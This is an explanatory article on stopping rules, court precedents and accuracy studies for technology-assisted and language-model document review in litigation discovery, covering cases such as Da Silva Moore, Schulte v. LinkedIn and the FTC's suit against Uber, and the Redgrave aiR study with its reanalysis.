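An alternative to a recall target is to stop when finding the next responsive document would cost more than the document is worth. A recall target does not reflect the value of the remaining documents. If a share *x* of the latest batch is responsive, finding the next responsive document means reading about 1/*x* documents. A contract lawyer who bills $40 an hour and reads 50 documents an hour costs 80 cents a document, so the next responsive document costs about $16 when 5% of a batch is responsive and $80 when 1% is.

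The two approaches can lead to opposite decisions. In an easy collection, finding another responsive document may still cost only a few dollars at 80% recall, so a lawyer who compares cost with value would continue past the target. In a difficult one, it may cost $80 at 50% recall, and the same lawyer might stop well short of the target.

*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) shows how to calculate whether another document is worth reading when a search leads to a decision. Suppose a patent examiner thinks there is a 30% chance that an earlier document invalidates an application, and that granting an invalid patent would be $10,000 worse than refusing it. If the examiner would otherwise grant the patent, learning for certain whether such a document exists would be worth 30% of $10,000, or $3,000. If the next document has a 1% chance of settling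 the question, reading it is worth at most $30. The examiner should stop once that value falls below the cost of reading.

In one test on patents, this rule ended the search after an average of 3.4 documents, with recall of 8%, and led to the right decision 89% of the time. The quantile rule of Lewis and colleagues led to the right decision every time but required 2,148 documents. Fletcher and Stevenson judge their rule much better overall, but that judgment depends on the price they chose for reading. At that price, reading 2,148 documents cost more than five times what the best possible decision could gain, so any rule that required so much reading would have ranked below theirs.

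The stopping rule in their other 2026 study, *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, doesn't require prices. It ends a search of medical research when the evidence shows with 95% confidence that a diagnostic test is above or below a required level of accuracy. Across 135 questions about whether tests detected at least 75% of cases of a disease, the rule saved 74% of the reading and gave the same answer as the full evidence 93% of the time, even though its recall was only 42%. A version of the knee method saved slightly more reading and agreed with the full evidence 98% of the time. On a second set of questions, about false alarms, the new rule saved more reading than the knee method but agreed with the full evidence slightly less often.

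These rules are hard to transfer to discovery. People searching for patents or medical studies want the answer themselves, whereas in a lawsuit the producing party pays for the search and the requesting party benefits. A producing party that expected the next document to damage its case would assign that document a negative value. The parties also can't easily agree on when the evidence is sufficient, since they use the documents to argue about many undecided questions. They can set a recall target without agreeing on what any document is worth, but a judge applying proportionality still has to weigh the likely benefit of further searching against its cost.

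## What courts permitted and what the other side may check

American discovery rules require the producing party to make a reasonable search, proportional to the needs of the case, and require a lawyer to certify it with a signature. The rules don't set a recall target.

Rule 26(b)(1) lists six factors for judging proportionality: the importance of the issues, the amount in dispute, each side's access to the information, each side's resources, how much the discovery would help resolve the issues, and whether its burden outweighs its likely benefit. A judge can use these factors to narrow or end a search, or to shift its cost to the requesting party, as a federal court in Kansas did in *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems*.

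Under Rule 26(g), a lawyer who signs a discovery response certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe it follows the rules, has no improper purpose such as delay, and isn't unreasonable. If the certification violates the rule without substantial justification, the court must penalise the lawyer, the client or both. The test is whether the inquiry was reasonable, so a lawyer can comply and still miss important documents. The lawyer makes the same certification, and is equally answerable for it, whether software or associates reviewed the documents.

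### The first approvals

Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, wrote the first published opinion on TAR in February 2012. The case, *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, concerned sex discrimination at an advertising conglomerate. The defendant MSL wanted to use predictive coding on about three million electronic documents. *Technology-Assisted Review* (Burns and Morton, 2014) quotes much of the opinion.

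MSL first proposed to review only the 40,000 documents that its software ranked highest, at $5 each, for a total of $200,000. Peck refused. Proportionality depends on results as well as costs, he said, and a cutoff of 40,000 wouldn't do if it left a large number of highly relevant documents below the line. Nobody could know that until the software had been through its training. He accepted the rest of MSL's plan, which had four steps:

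1. Senior attorneys would label a random sample of 2,399 emails, along with documents from keyword searches. These included about 4,000 that MSL found with the plaintiffs' own keywords.
2. The software would train on these labels. In each of seven further rounds, the attorneys would read at least 500 more documents to see whether it was still finding new relevant ones.
3. After the seventh round, they would read a random sample of 2,399 documents from those the software had discarded.
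4. MSL would show the plaintiffs every document its lawyers had labelled at any stage, including the irrelevant ones, unless it was privileged.

MSL's lawyers would read about 12,300 documents, roughly 0.4% of the collection, plus those from MSL's own keyword searches. The plaintiffs could check nearly all of the labels.

The plaintiffs objected two weeks later. They argued that Rule 26(g) required MSL's lawyers to certify the production as complete and correct, which they could not do for documents nobody had read. Peck replied that this wording covers only initial disclosures, the basic information that parties exchange without being asked, and that a response to a request has to be reasonable and proportional. The plaintiffs also invoked the rule on the reliability of expert evidence, but Peck held that it governs what a court may hear at trial, not how lawyers find documents.

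The plaintiffs' best objection was that they couldn't tell whether the method was reliable. MSL's plan didn't say how many missed documents would be too many. Even if the final sample contained no relevant documents, around 3,700 relevant documents could remain among the discards. Peck called the concern premature and left the plaintiffs free to raise it again during or after the review, which he promised to supervise closely. He had already published an article in favour of the method, and the plaintiffs later asked him to withdraw from the case. He refused, and the district judge upheld his order.

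Two months after Peck's opinion, a Virginia state judge let the defendants in *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation* use predictive coding, although the other side opposed it outright. The defendants estimated that reading two million documents would take 20,000 hours, cost $2 million and find 60% of the relevant ones. They expected keyword searches to find 20%, and predictive coding to find at least 75% at a fraction of the cost. Their 60% figure is close to the average in Grossman and Cormack's 2011 comparison, and their 20% figure is close to the average in Blair and Maron's study. Neither study examined the defendants' files.

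The plaintiffs answered that they were entitled to all the responsive documents, not 75% of them. In a short order, the judge allowed predictive coding without commenting on that figure, and let any party that received the documents complain later that they were incomplete.

That October, a Delaware judge went further in *EORHB v. HOA Holdings* and ordered both sides to use predictive coding, although neither had asked for it. He later let the plaintiffs return to traditional review because they had so few relevant documents that the software would probably cost more than it was worth.

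### From permission to routine

In the mining dispute *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Peck wrote that it was now settled that courts would permit a producing party to use TAR if it wanted to. In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), a woman suing the city for discrimination wanted it to use TAR, but the city preferred keywords. Peck thought TAR was cheaper and better, but he refused to force the city to use it. He wrote that refusing to use TAR might one day be unreasonable, but wasn't yet.

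Peck relied on Sedona Principle 6, a guideline from the Sedona Conference, a legal research organisation. The principle holds that the producing party is best placed to choose how to preserve and produce its own electronic information. After *Rio Tinto* and *Hyles*, a producing party could generally choose whether to use TAR, even if its opponent objected.

Courts outside the United States reached similar results, often citing the American cases. In *Irish Bank Resolution Corporation v. Quinn* (2015), the Irish High Court approved predictive coding for about 680,000 documents over the other side's objection, provided the process was transparent enough. In *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property* (2016), an English court approved it for more than three million documents after the parties had agreed to use it. The judge noted that no rule forbade the method and that he had seen no evidence that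 it was less accurate than having people read the documents. A few months later, in *Brown v. BCA Trading*, another English judge approved it over an objection.

In Australia, the Supreme Court of Victoria allowed TAR in *McConnell Dowell v. Santam* (2016), a construction dispute with 1.4 million documents. Reading them at a minute each would have taken more than 23,000 hours. In practice guidance the following year, the court said that TAR would ordinarily count as a reasonable search method.

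British courts have been more cautious about language models than American courts. The UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal neither required nor forbade AI-assisted review in *Gormsen v. Meta Platforms* (December 2025). According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, which draws on an account by the law firm Burges Salmon, the tribunal accepted the technology as an aid to human reviewers under rigorous checks. It also questioned whether such tools could handle a case that complex.

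### Whether cost forced the change

One explanation for this history is that reading documents became too expensive and lawyers had to find a substitute. The litigants' arguments support this, since MSL, the *Global Aerospace* defendants and the parties in *Pyrrho* all cited the cost of review.

High review costs gave companies a motive to use TAR years before a court gave them any assurance that they could, so cost alone doesn't explain the timing. None of the eight companies RAND studied was using predictive coding for review, which RAND attributed mainly to lawyers' fear of being the first to defend it in court. Peck addressed that fear when he wrote that lawyers no longer had to worry about being the "guinea pig" for judicial acceptance.

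Lawyers could also reduce the cost of review by using search terms to narrow the set of documents. Most did, and courts had accepted this for years with little testing. New York City still preferred keywords in 2016, even though the judge told it that TAR would be cheaper. High review costs and court permission therefore didn't guarantee that lawyers would adopt TAR.

Peck also cited Grossman and Cormack's 2011 comparison and the Verizon study by Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot as evidence that computerised review was at least as accurate as manual review. Both studies have serious weaknesses, but they gave him evidence beyond a vendor's promises. Without them, he would have had to approve the method on cost alone, and he had just refused to accept a cutoff on that basis.

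The opinions can't show whether lawyers would have adopted TAR without them, since better or cheaper software might have persuaded lawyers anyway. They do show that cost influenced adoption partly through the law. Under the proportionality rule, expense is a legal reason to accept an incomplete search, so the high cost of reading documents made it easier to get permission to use TAR.

Permission also changed what judges expected. In *Chevron v. Donziger* (2013), a law firm complained that a subpoena was too burdensome, and the judge asked how much predictive coding would reduce the work. Burns and Morton recount that the firm addressed the question only in one footnote, and the judge inferred that the answer wouldn't have helped the firm. The same year, in *Gabriel Technologies v. Qualcomm*, a court made the losing side pay $2.8 million that the defendants had paid H5, one of the companies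 in the 2011 comparison, to sort nearly 12 million records. The court found the expense reasonable because H5's work had apparently reduced the lawyers' billable hours.

### What each side wants to see

A producing party usually gains when documents that would hurt its case stay unfound, and searching less also saves it money. The threat of penalties discourages outright concealment, as does the chance that a hidden document may turn up in somebody else's files. But a party can benefit without hiding anything if its lawyers read the request a little narrowly or stop searching a little early. Harbison and colleagues thought that barristers in the Irish insurance lawsuit had become stricter when validating their own reviews, perhaps without meaning to.

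Requesting parties ask for several kinds of information, which reveal different faults. Error rates and recall figures can show that the software discarded too much. They reveal little if the producing party's lawyers misread the request and judged the validation sample by the same misreading. Training documents can expose that problem because they show what the lawyers accepted and rejected. A sample of rejected documents can also expose it, even when there was no training set.

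Producing parties object that some of these documents are privileged, but they can fairly easily leave those out, as MSL did. Their objection under the work-product doctrine is harder to resolve. The doctrine protects material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit, and above all their thinking about it. Producing parties argue that the choice and labelling of training documents reveal what their lawyers consider important.

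They also argue that a requesting party has no right to nonresponsive documents, and most rejected documents are nonresponsive. They cite Principle 6 and the rule against "discovery on discovery", under which a party normally can't investigate how its opponent searched unless it can point to something wrong with the result. Supporters of that rule argue that lawsuits are supposed to be about what happened between the parties. If each search led to discovery about the search itself, the cost could exceed the savings from TAR.

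### Rulings from 2013 to 2023

The two *Biomet* orders of 2013 set the pattern. Biomet had used keywords to cut 19.5 million documents to 3.5 million before applying predictive coding, and the plaintiffs wanted it to start again without the keywords. The judge thought predictive coding might well find more relevant documents if it came first, but testing that would cost Biomet a million dollars or more. He asked only whether Biomet's procedure satisfied its obligations, and decided that it did. Grossman and Cormack argued that the keywords had already lost about 40% of the responsive documents, but under the judge's ruling, the availability of a better procedure was not enough reason to make Biomet start again.

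Four months later the plaintiffs asked Biomet to identify which of the documents it had already produced to them had been used to train the software. The judge found Biomet's refusal "troubling" because Biomet hadn't explained what harm an answer would do. But he concluded that neither the Federal Rules nor the Sedona Conference's call for cooperation gave him the power to order an answer, so he could only urge Biomet to reconsider.

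The defendants in *Gordon v. Kaleida Health* made a similar argument that year, saying that Peck had never ordered MSL to share its training documents and that MSL had volunteered them. That is only partly right, because Peck had told MSL at a hearing that if it used predictive coding it would have to hand over its seed set (the documents used to begin training), including those marked irrelevant. The judge in *Gordon* didn't settle the point, because the defendants had said they were willing to discuss a protocol.

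In *Progressive Casualty Insurance v. Delaney* (2014), Progressive had agreed that its lawyers would review the documents that matched certain search terms, about 565,000 of them. When manual review proved too slow, it switched to predictive coding without its opponent's consent. The magistrate judge in Nevada held Progressive to the original terms and ordered it to produce the matching documents, with safeguards for privileged material. She said she would readily have approved a transparent plan that both sides had agreed to at the start. Progressive had broken an agreement and then asked for more freedom while disclosing less. The ruling doesn't mean that a party without such an agreement needs its opponent's consent.

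In *Winfield v. City of New York* (2017), a court ordered the city to give the plaintiffs a sample of 300 non-privileged documents after they challenged how its reviewers were labelling documents to train TAR. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018), a judge in Illinois extended testing to a review that used keywords. At the plaintiffs' request, he ordered a random sample of the documents that the search terms had excluded, without first requiring proof that the terms had missed something. He considered such a sample part of a reasonable inquiry under Rule 26(g) and found its burden acceptable.

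Later rulings deferred more to the producing party's choice of method. In the *Diisocyanates* antitrust litigation (2021), a special master criticized parts of the defendants' proposals but wouldn't make them adopt the plaintiffs' search terms and TAR procedures. In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL* (2023), another Illinois judge let a company apply TAR to documents that search terms had already selected, over its opponent's objection.

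Judges were thus much more willing to order a sample than to choose the search method. A sample costs little, leaves the producing party in charge of its own review, and can settle a dispute over whether anything is wrong with it. But requesting parties could not count on getting one. Those that did usually had an agreement to rely on or some evidence of bad labelling. The plaintiffs in *Rockford* were unusual in needing neither.

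### *Schulte v. LinkedIn*

The first close test of these rules for generative AI review came in June 2026, in a case where subscribers to LinkedIn's paid service accused the company of monopolising a market. LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs 25 search strings and disclosed that it would review the matching documents with Relativity aiR, a tool in which a language model classifies each document from written instructions. When the plaintiffs asked for more information, LinkedIn said there was no training set, the tool would make the final decisions on responsiveness, and people would check samples from each category.

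The plaintiffs asked the court to forbid the search strings, to make LinkedIn run the tool on the complete files of 19 employees, and to order the company to disclose elusion estimates, error rates and the number of people checking the tool. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all three requests. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) explains her reasons.

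The plaintiffs had never argued that any particular search string was too narrow. Dropping the strings would have been expensive, since the files of just two of the employees came to about 800 gigabytes. Beeler told the parties to discuss the strings and come back if they couldn't agree. So cheaper review didn't entitle the plaintiffs to a larger search, because LinkedIn would still have had to pay for processing, hosting and some human review.

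Beeler refused the figures on two grounds. First, the order governing electronic documents required a party to disclose only that it intended to use TAR. She treated Relativity aiR as a form of TAR, so LinkedIn had done more than the order required. Second, she held that the plaintiffs had shown no specific deficiency. They had pointed to the size of the collection to be reviewed, 204,444 documents, but she thought size alone did not show a deficiency.

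The second ground puts a requesting party in a difficult position. Only the producing party can measure elusion, as ComplexDiscovery observes, so a plaintiff needs evidence of a failure before it can see the figures that would best reveal one. It can look for other signs, such as replies missing from an email thread, an important employee with suspiciously few documents, or a message that a third party produced but the defendant didn't. These signs are good for detecting a large, concentrated failure, but a review that missed 30% of the responsive documents more or less evenly might leave few of them.

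Producing the figures would have taken little extra work. LinkedIn was already having people check samples, and reading a fresh sample of 2,400 documents at 50 an hour takes 48 hours, compared with more than 4,000 hours for all 204,444. A stronger reason to refuse is that disclosing the figures would have led to further argument. An elusion estimate depends on who judged the sample and how strictly, so the plaintiffs would probably have asked about that too, and then asked to see the documents.

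Peck, now in private practice, and Reema Holz, of the same firm, regard *Schulte* as the first case in which a federal court let generative AI make the final decision on responsiveness. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) more cautiously calls it one of the first decisions on generative AI as the reviewer. But the plaintiffs never challenged that part of LinkedIn's plan, so Beeler let it stand without having to decide whether a language model is accurate enough to make the final decision. Her order doesn't bind other courts, and it is better authority on what a requesting party must show than on a language model's abilities.

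It also leaves in place the requirement that a lawyer sign the discovery response. ComplexDiscovery argues that when nobody reads most of the documents, the reasonable inquiry under Rule 26(g) consists of writing the instructions, sampling the results and keeping records of both. Peck's firm, DLA Piper (2026), likewise treats measuring elusion, precision and recall as an important part of a defensible review, even where an opponent can't demand those measurements. A producing party that skipped them would have little to offer in its defense if someone later found a serious gap in the production.

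### Rulings since *Schulte*

One day after Beeler's order entered the docket, Thomas Hixson, another magistrate judge in the same federal district, took a different approach. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was suing Uber and thought Uber would produce far too few documents. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reports that the FTC asked Hixson to raise the recall target for Uber's TAR from 75% to 85%, and to order a sample of the training documents that Uber's reviewers had marked non-responsive.

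Hixson refused the first request because Uber's deadline was 11 days away. He granted the second and ordered Uber to produce 300 non-privileged documents from the initial seed set. Uber's reviewers had judged only about 10% of the documents responsive. Uber said this was because its search terms were broad, while the FTC suspected that the reviewers were too strict. Hixson saw no way to decide between them without data, and said he could order Uber to retrain the software if the sample showed a problem.

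A sample of 300 is small but suits this question. Suppose the reviewers correctly accepted 100 of every 1,000 seed documents, but 5% of the 900 they rejected were in fact responsive. They would have missed 45 responsive documents and found only 69% of them all. A sample of 300 rejected documents would contain about 15 of these mistakes, enough for the FTC to notice. Uber could still have reported 75% recall without revealing the problem, because recall would have been measured by its reviewers' own standard.

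Uber argued that its training documents were work product. Hixson replied that if rejecting a document reveals a lawyer's thinking, so does accepting one, and then no party would ever have to produce anything. This refutes the claim that every label is secret, but it is less effective against the objection in *Biomet* that the rules entitle a requesting party to responsive documents and don't mention non-responsive ones. Hixson's practical answer to that objection is that nobody can test whether documents are non-responsive without looking at some of them.

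Differences in the evidence don't easily explain why the two rulings differ. The FTC relied mainly on a low number of documents, as the *Schulte* plaintiffs had, and Uber disputed the FTC's arithmetic. The FTC had a more definite theory of what had gone wrong and asked for documents that would test it. But Hixson ordered data because the dispute couldn't be resolved without them, whereas Beeler wanted evidence of a deficiency first.

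Parties can avoid the question by agreeing on disclosure in advance. In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, also in northern California, a protocol entered on 7 July 2026 requires the parties to disclose the AI model and version, all instructions given to it, and any change to those instructions within three business days. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) expresses surprise that the parties agreed to share their instructions without treating them as work product.

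The protocol also calls for a random sample of the documents the AI rejects, with an expected elusion rate (the share of rejected documents that are responsive) of no more than 3%. If responsive documents are rare, even a review that misses most of them could meet that limit. The requesting party may therefore find the instructions more useful than the elusion rate, because it can spot a badly drafted definition of what is responsive by reading them.

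A court in Connecticut has ordered a party to disclose AI instructions against its will, but the instructions were used for an expert witness's report. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, an environmental case, the plaintiff's expert and her research assistant had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out documents for the report. A magistrate judge ordered disclosure in May 2026 because an expert's methods are open to examination. Favro points out in *Court Issues Production Order for AI Search Prompts* that the judge didn't weigh proportionality in this order or decide whether the instructions were work product.

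The district judge upheld the order in November 2026 and added a second reason. As Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) explains, an expert must disclose the basis for her opinions, and the instructions that determined which documents she read are part of that basis. This reasoning is hard to apply to document review, because a lawyer who selects documents for production isn't giving evidence about them. The ruling also came late for the defendants, since nobody had kept a complete record of the instructions.

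Judges have been less willing to trust AI with decisions about privilege. *Meta To Rereview MDL Privilege Claims Under Special Master* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California criticised Meta's privilege claims in the social media addiction litigation and refused to let the company use an AI tool to review 170,000 documents again. Meta agreed to have an independent special master re-examine documents it had withheld. The judge's distrust of Meta's earlier claims may explain the refusal as much as any doubt about the tool.

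Government investigators can get more from a company than most litigants can. Mondaq's *Generative AI Does Not Eliminate Discovery Burden* says that prosecutors often demand details of a company's TAR protocol and sometimes insist that the company apply generative AI before any search terms. A company under investigation has fewer procedural protections than one in a civil lawsuit and more reason to appear cooperative, so it may agree, without a ruling, to the same request that failed in *Schulte*.

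### Whether TAR faced a stricter test than people

In its first years, TAR faced closer checking than manual review did. The plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* could look at documents that MSL's lawyers had marked irrelevant, and MSL agreed to check a sample of the documents it discarded. In manual review, opponents hardly ever saw what junior lawyers had rejected. No rule required those lawyers to test their rejections, although Voorhees had shown in 2000 how often trained assessors disagree about relevance.

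Peck later came to think this was wrong. In *Rio Tinto* he wrote that courts shouldn't hold TAR to a higher standard than keywords or manual review, because parties would avoid it if they expected to spend the savings on legal argument. He also noted that the other side could check a review without seeing the training documents, for example by estimating recall at the end, looking for gaps in the production, or sampling the documents the software rejected. Training documents matter less in a CAL review because the software keeps learning from every later decision reviewers make.

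There were good reasons to check TAR more closely in 2012. It had no record in court, and its errors can be more systematic than a reviewer's. If MSL's lawyers had labelled complaints about promotion as irrelevant, the software might have discarded every such complaint in three million documents. Reviewers with the right instructions would miss some through carelessness and catch others, though reviewers with the wrong instructions could also miss them all. Checking 2,399 discarded documents was also little work compared with reading the rest.

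These reasons for testing TAR don't justify leaving manual review untested. In the 2011 comparison, professional reviewers had recall as low as 25%, and nobody would have known without a sample. Testing only the newer method could also steer cautious lawyers towards a worse method, as Peck feared.

Some judges responded by testing people and keywords as well. In a 2012 case about government records, *National Day Laborer Organizing Network*, Judge Shira Scheindlin wrote that tests of the FBI's manual search would have given her much more confidence in it. *Rockford* required a sample after a keyword search, and the Broiler Chicken protocol applied to both manual review and TAR. In litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, a 2025 order let Uber sample some plaintiffs' social media activity and challenge their lawyers' decisions about what was responsive. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery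 Guidance from 2025 Cases* notes that the court acknowledged the order departed from traditional practice, in which the producing party decides.

*Schulte* instead achieves equal treatment by giving a language model's decisions the same protection from inquiry that lawyers' decisions have traditionally had. Toal and colleagues welcome Beeler's ruling as a sign that generative AI needs no special scrutiny, and it does avoid penalising a party for choosing a newer tool. But the traditional protection developed when parties had few practical ways to measure a review, and it was never evidence that reviewers were accurate. A requesting party that wants the review measured does best now to negotiate for this before the review starts, as WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) advises. The parties in *Cerebras* put such terms in their protocol.

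## Review by language models working from written instructions

Relativity aiR, the tool LinkedIn used in *Schulte*, uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. It works from a few pages of written instructions instead of the thousands of labelled examples that predictive coding needs.

In a large review, senior lawyers already write a protocol that explains the case to the contract lawyers and defines which documents are responsive. In *Beyond the Bar* (2024), Omrani, Yang and colleagues gave a language model much the same text. They say that labelling training documents suits lawsuits poorly. Each case has its own definition of responsiveness, so lawyers can seldom reuse old labels. New documents keep arriving for months or years, so lawyers have to keep labelling. Training sets also lead to disputes over what the other side may see.

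### From instructions to classifications

To draft the model's instructions, Omrani and colleagues copied the parts of the protocol that defined responsiveness, identified important people and terms, and described the issues in the case. They left out the parts on privilege and personal data because irrelevant text was likely to make the model's decisions worse. They then used a fixed template to instruct the model to quote passages that might make the document responsive, give reasons for and against responsiveness, and choose a score from 1 (not responsive) to 4 (very responsive). The model received one document at a time, so it couldn't use an earlier email to make sense of a later one.

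In the process Ahmadia and colleagues describe, lawyers then try the draft on a small, varied set of documents, look at where they disagree with the model, and revise. Next, a person judges a random sample of about 1,000 documents without seeing the model's answers. Whoever writes the instructions shouldn't judge that sample or know what is in it, since they could tailor the instructions to it. If recall and precision are good enough, the model classifies the whole collection; otherwise, the lawyers revise the instructions and test again. Ahmadia and colleagues also recommend a final validation sample, because the collection may have grown and people may have overruled some of the model's decisions.

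Revising the instructions until they test well creates the same bias as repeatedly checking whether a review can stop. If each test uses a fresh sample containing 73 responsive documents, instructions with a true recall of 75% have about a 16% chance of scoring 80% or more on one test, but a nearly 60% chance of doing so at least once in five.

Generative AI review can eliminate two large sets of human judgments, the labels that train a classifier and the contract lawyers' first reading of each document. People still decide what counts as responsive, read documents while drafting the instructions, judge the test samples and check for privilege, and a lawyer still signs the discovery response. People may also read documents the model marks as borderline.

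Written instructions do not reduce the validation sample, and 1,000 documents are far too few when only 1% are responsive. In that case, estimating recall even to within ten percentage points takes more than twice as many judgments as training S-CAL. Compared with S-CAL, written instructions therefore remove the reading required for training, which is a smaller task than the reading required for validation.

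### The 2024 test in a live lawsuit

Omrani and colleagues ran their prototype during an American lawsuit in which contract lawyers had reviewed 118,534 documents. The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-4, and later GPT-4 Turbo, on samples of the collection. Senior attorneys on the case judged about 550 documents to set the standard.

| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Contract lawyers | 55% | 91% |
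| GPT-4 | 96% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89% | 61% |

The models worked only from the first version of the protocol, while the contract lawyers had learned about the case as they went along. On the other hand, the senior attorneys could see both the contract lawyers' decisions and GPT-4's output, so their judgments weren't blind.

This matters most for the documents that the contract lawyers had rejected and GPT-4 had accepted. The senior attorneys checked 90 of these and agreed with GPT-4 on 38. Extrapolated to the whole collection, those 38 represent about 23,000 documents, more than two-fifths of all the responsive ones. If the attorneys had wrongly agreed with GPT-4 because of its output in ten of the 38 cases, GPT-4's actual precision would have been about 53%, and the contract lawyers' actual recall about 62%, still much lower than GPT-4's.

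The collection's richness is a bigger problem. The published counts imply that about 45% of the documents were responsive and that GPT-4 accepted 72% of the whole collection. A reviewer who accepted everything would have had perfect recall and 45% precision. Using GPT-4 therefore let the lawyers set aside 28% of the collection while losing 4% of the responsive documents. That is useful, but less impressive than 96% recall suggests.

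In *Does the LLMperor Have New Clothes?* (National Law Review, 2024), Grossman, Cormack and Jason Baron, a professor at the University of Maryland, criticised the unusually high richness in Omrani and colleagues' study. They also objected that the study compared the model only with contract lawyers and not with an established form of TAR. At the time, they knew of no research showing that language models improved on the best TAR methods.

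*Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, 2026) compared aiR's decisions with those of human reviewers on 1,600 documents from a client's earlier case. The pre-publication version reported recall of 89%, and the published version reported 83.9%. Precision was about 85% in both. These figures measure agreement with the reviewers, so they can't show whether aiR was better than the reviewers or than TAR.

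### The Redgrave study

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a direct comparison with TAR. Its lead author, Robert Keeling, is now the firm's co-managing partner. In 2020 he argued that lawyers should check what predictive coding selects.

The study used 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry, all from the drug maker Mallinckrodt. A document was responsive only if it went beyond mentioning opioids or sales and contained evidence that someone had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded federal rules on marketing drugs and handling controlled substances.

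In the managed review, Relativity's active learning software ranked the documents, and a team of 24 people read 34,409 of them in that order. The contract lawyers' decisions were final. They later read the other 10,595 documents, which gave the researchers a human decision on every document. The review company Cimplifi ran the managed review, and its *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) reports that the reviewers didn't know they were in a study. In the other review, a lawyer wrote instructions for aiR, and aiR's decisions were final.

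A subject-matter expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing aiR's answers and found 73 responsive. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Managed review | aiR |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from the sample | 120 | 224 |
| Responsive documents found | 47 | 64 |
| Responsive documents missed | 26 | 9 |
| Recall | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) |
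| Precision | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) |
| Elusion | 3% | 1% |
| Lawyers' time | 1,123 hours | 18 hours |

The difference in recall is too large to attribute to chance. aiR found 17 more responsive documents in the sample than the managed review did, and also selected 87 more irrelevant ones.

Keeling, in *Results Are In*, an article on Relativity's website, puts the time saved at roughly 98%. That figure excludes any time spent reading what aiR selects, although Keeling writes that the larger selection would go to people for "potential human review". Across the whole collection, aiR would have selected about 10,000 documents. At the contract lawyers' speed of 31 to 40 documents an hour, reading them would take another 250 to 330 hours. Including that time, the saving would be between 69% and 76%.

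The managed review's own validation greatly overestimated recall. According to *Gen AI TAR*, Cameron's close reading of the working paper for the trade publication Legal IT Insider, the team used the standard method of sampling the documents it had set aside and estimated recall at 100%. The expert's sample put it at 64%. The software had put almost all the responsive documents in front of the reviewers, so the team's estimate was nearly right for the software alone. But like other elusion tests, the check didn't count responsive documents that the reviewers had mistakenly rejected. The software also used those rejections as training data.

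### Cormack and Grossman's reanalysis

Redgrave gave its data to Cormack and Grossman, who published a reanalysis in October 2026. They concluded that aiR was comparable to the managed review but no better.

Cormack and Grossman's main objection is that, in Redgrave's comparison, contract lawyers could reject documents selected by the active learning software but not those selected by the other tool. The active learning software had selected 71 of the 73 documents that the expert judged responsive, but the contract lawyers then rejected about a third of them. Cormack and Grossman therefore calculated recall for both tools with and without the contract lawyers' decisions.

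| Who makes the final decision | Active learning | aiR |
|---|---|---|
| Contract lawyers (filtered) | 64% | 59.5% |
| The software (unfiltered) | 97.2% | 88% |

The filtered row is strong evidence for their view. When the same contract lawyers check aiR's selections, its advantage in recall disappears, so a firm that bought aiR and had these lawyers confirm its choices would have ended up with about the same recall as before.

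The unfiltered row shows much less, because the active learning software's "selection" was everything it had shown the reviewers. That was about three-quarters of the collection, and only about 9% of it was responsive. aiR selected 22% of the collection. Cormack and Grossman concede that a court would probably consider this use of active learning disproportionate.

Their test of S-CAL is a fairer comparison. They trained it on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions, none of them from the expert's sample, and repeated the experiment 20 times. On average it roughly matched aiR, both at the setting that gave 88% recall and at a stricter one. At the contract lawyers' speed, 2,000 decisions take 50 to 65 hours. So S-CAL, which was published in 2016, could already have removed about 95% of the 1,123 hours, and most of the saving Keeling reports doesn't depend on a language model.

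S-CAL learned from the contract lawyers' decisions, yet its overlap with the expert was 36%, slightly higher than their 32%. This is probably because the lawyers' mistakes were scattered, and a classifier learns mostly from what reviewers' decisions have in common. aiR's overlap with the expert was 28% at the more inclusive setting and 42% at the stricter one. The sample had so few responsive documents that the difference between 36% and 42% could easily be chance. These figures support the claim that S-CAL did about as well as aiR, but not that it did better.

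Cormack and Grossman also point out that the contract lawyers, the person who wrote aiR's instructions and the expert had different ideas of what was responsive. The person who wrote the instructions may simply have had an idea closer to the expert's. That would be a flaw in a test of two technologies, but it may be a real advantage of using written instructions. The model applies one well-informed lawyer's interpretation to every document, without two dozen other people having to interpret it first. A good test would give the same lawyer 18 hours to write instructions or 18 hours to label documents for S-CAL (about 700 documents at 40 an hour) and compare the results.

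Keeling and his co-authors don't appear to have replied publicly to the reanalysis, which is only days old. They have a reasonable defence, because many firms use managed review with active learning, and a firm deciding whether to replace it needs to know how the two complete processes compare. Redgrave's figures provide that comparison for one case and one team of reviewers. They can't show that a language model is a better classifier than older software, and Cameron thinks the headline of the Keeling article, "Better Than TAR. Nearly Expert", slightly overstates the result for a similar reason.

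Grossman and Cormack had already written, in reply to Keeling's 2020 paper, that having people screen the software's selections raises precision but lowers recall. In the Redgrave study, the lost recall counted against the older technology.

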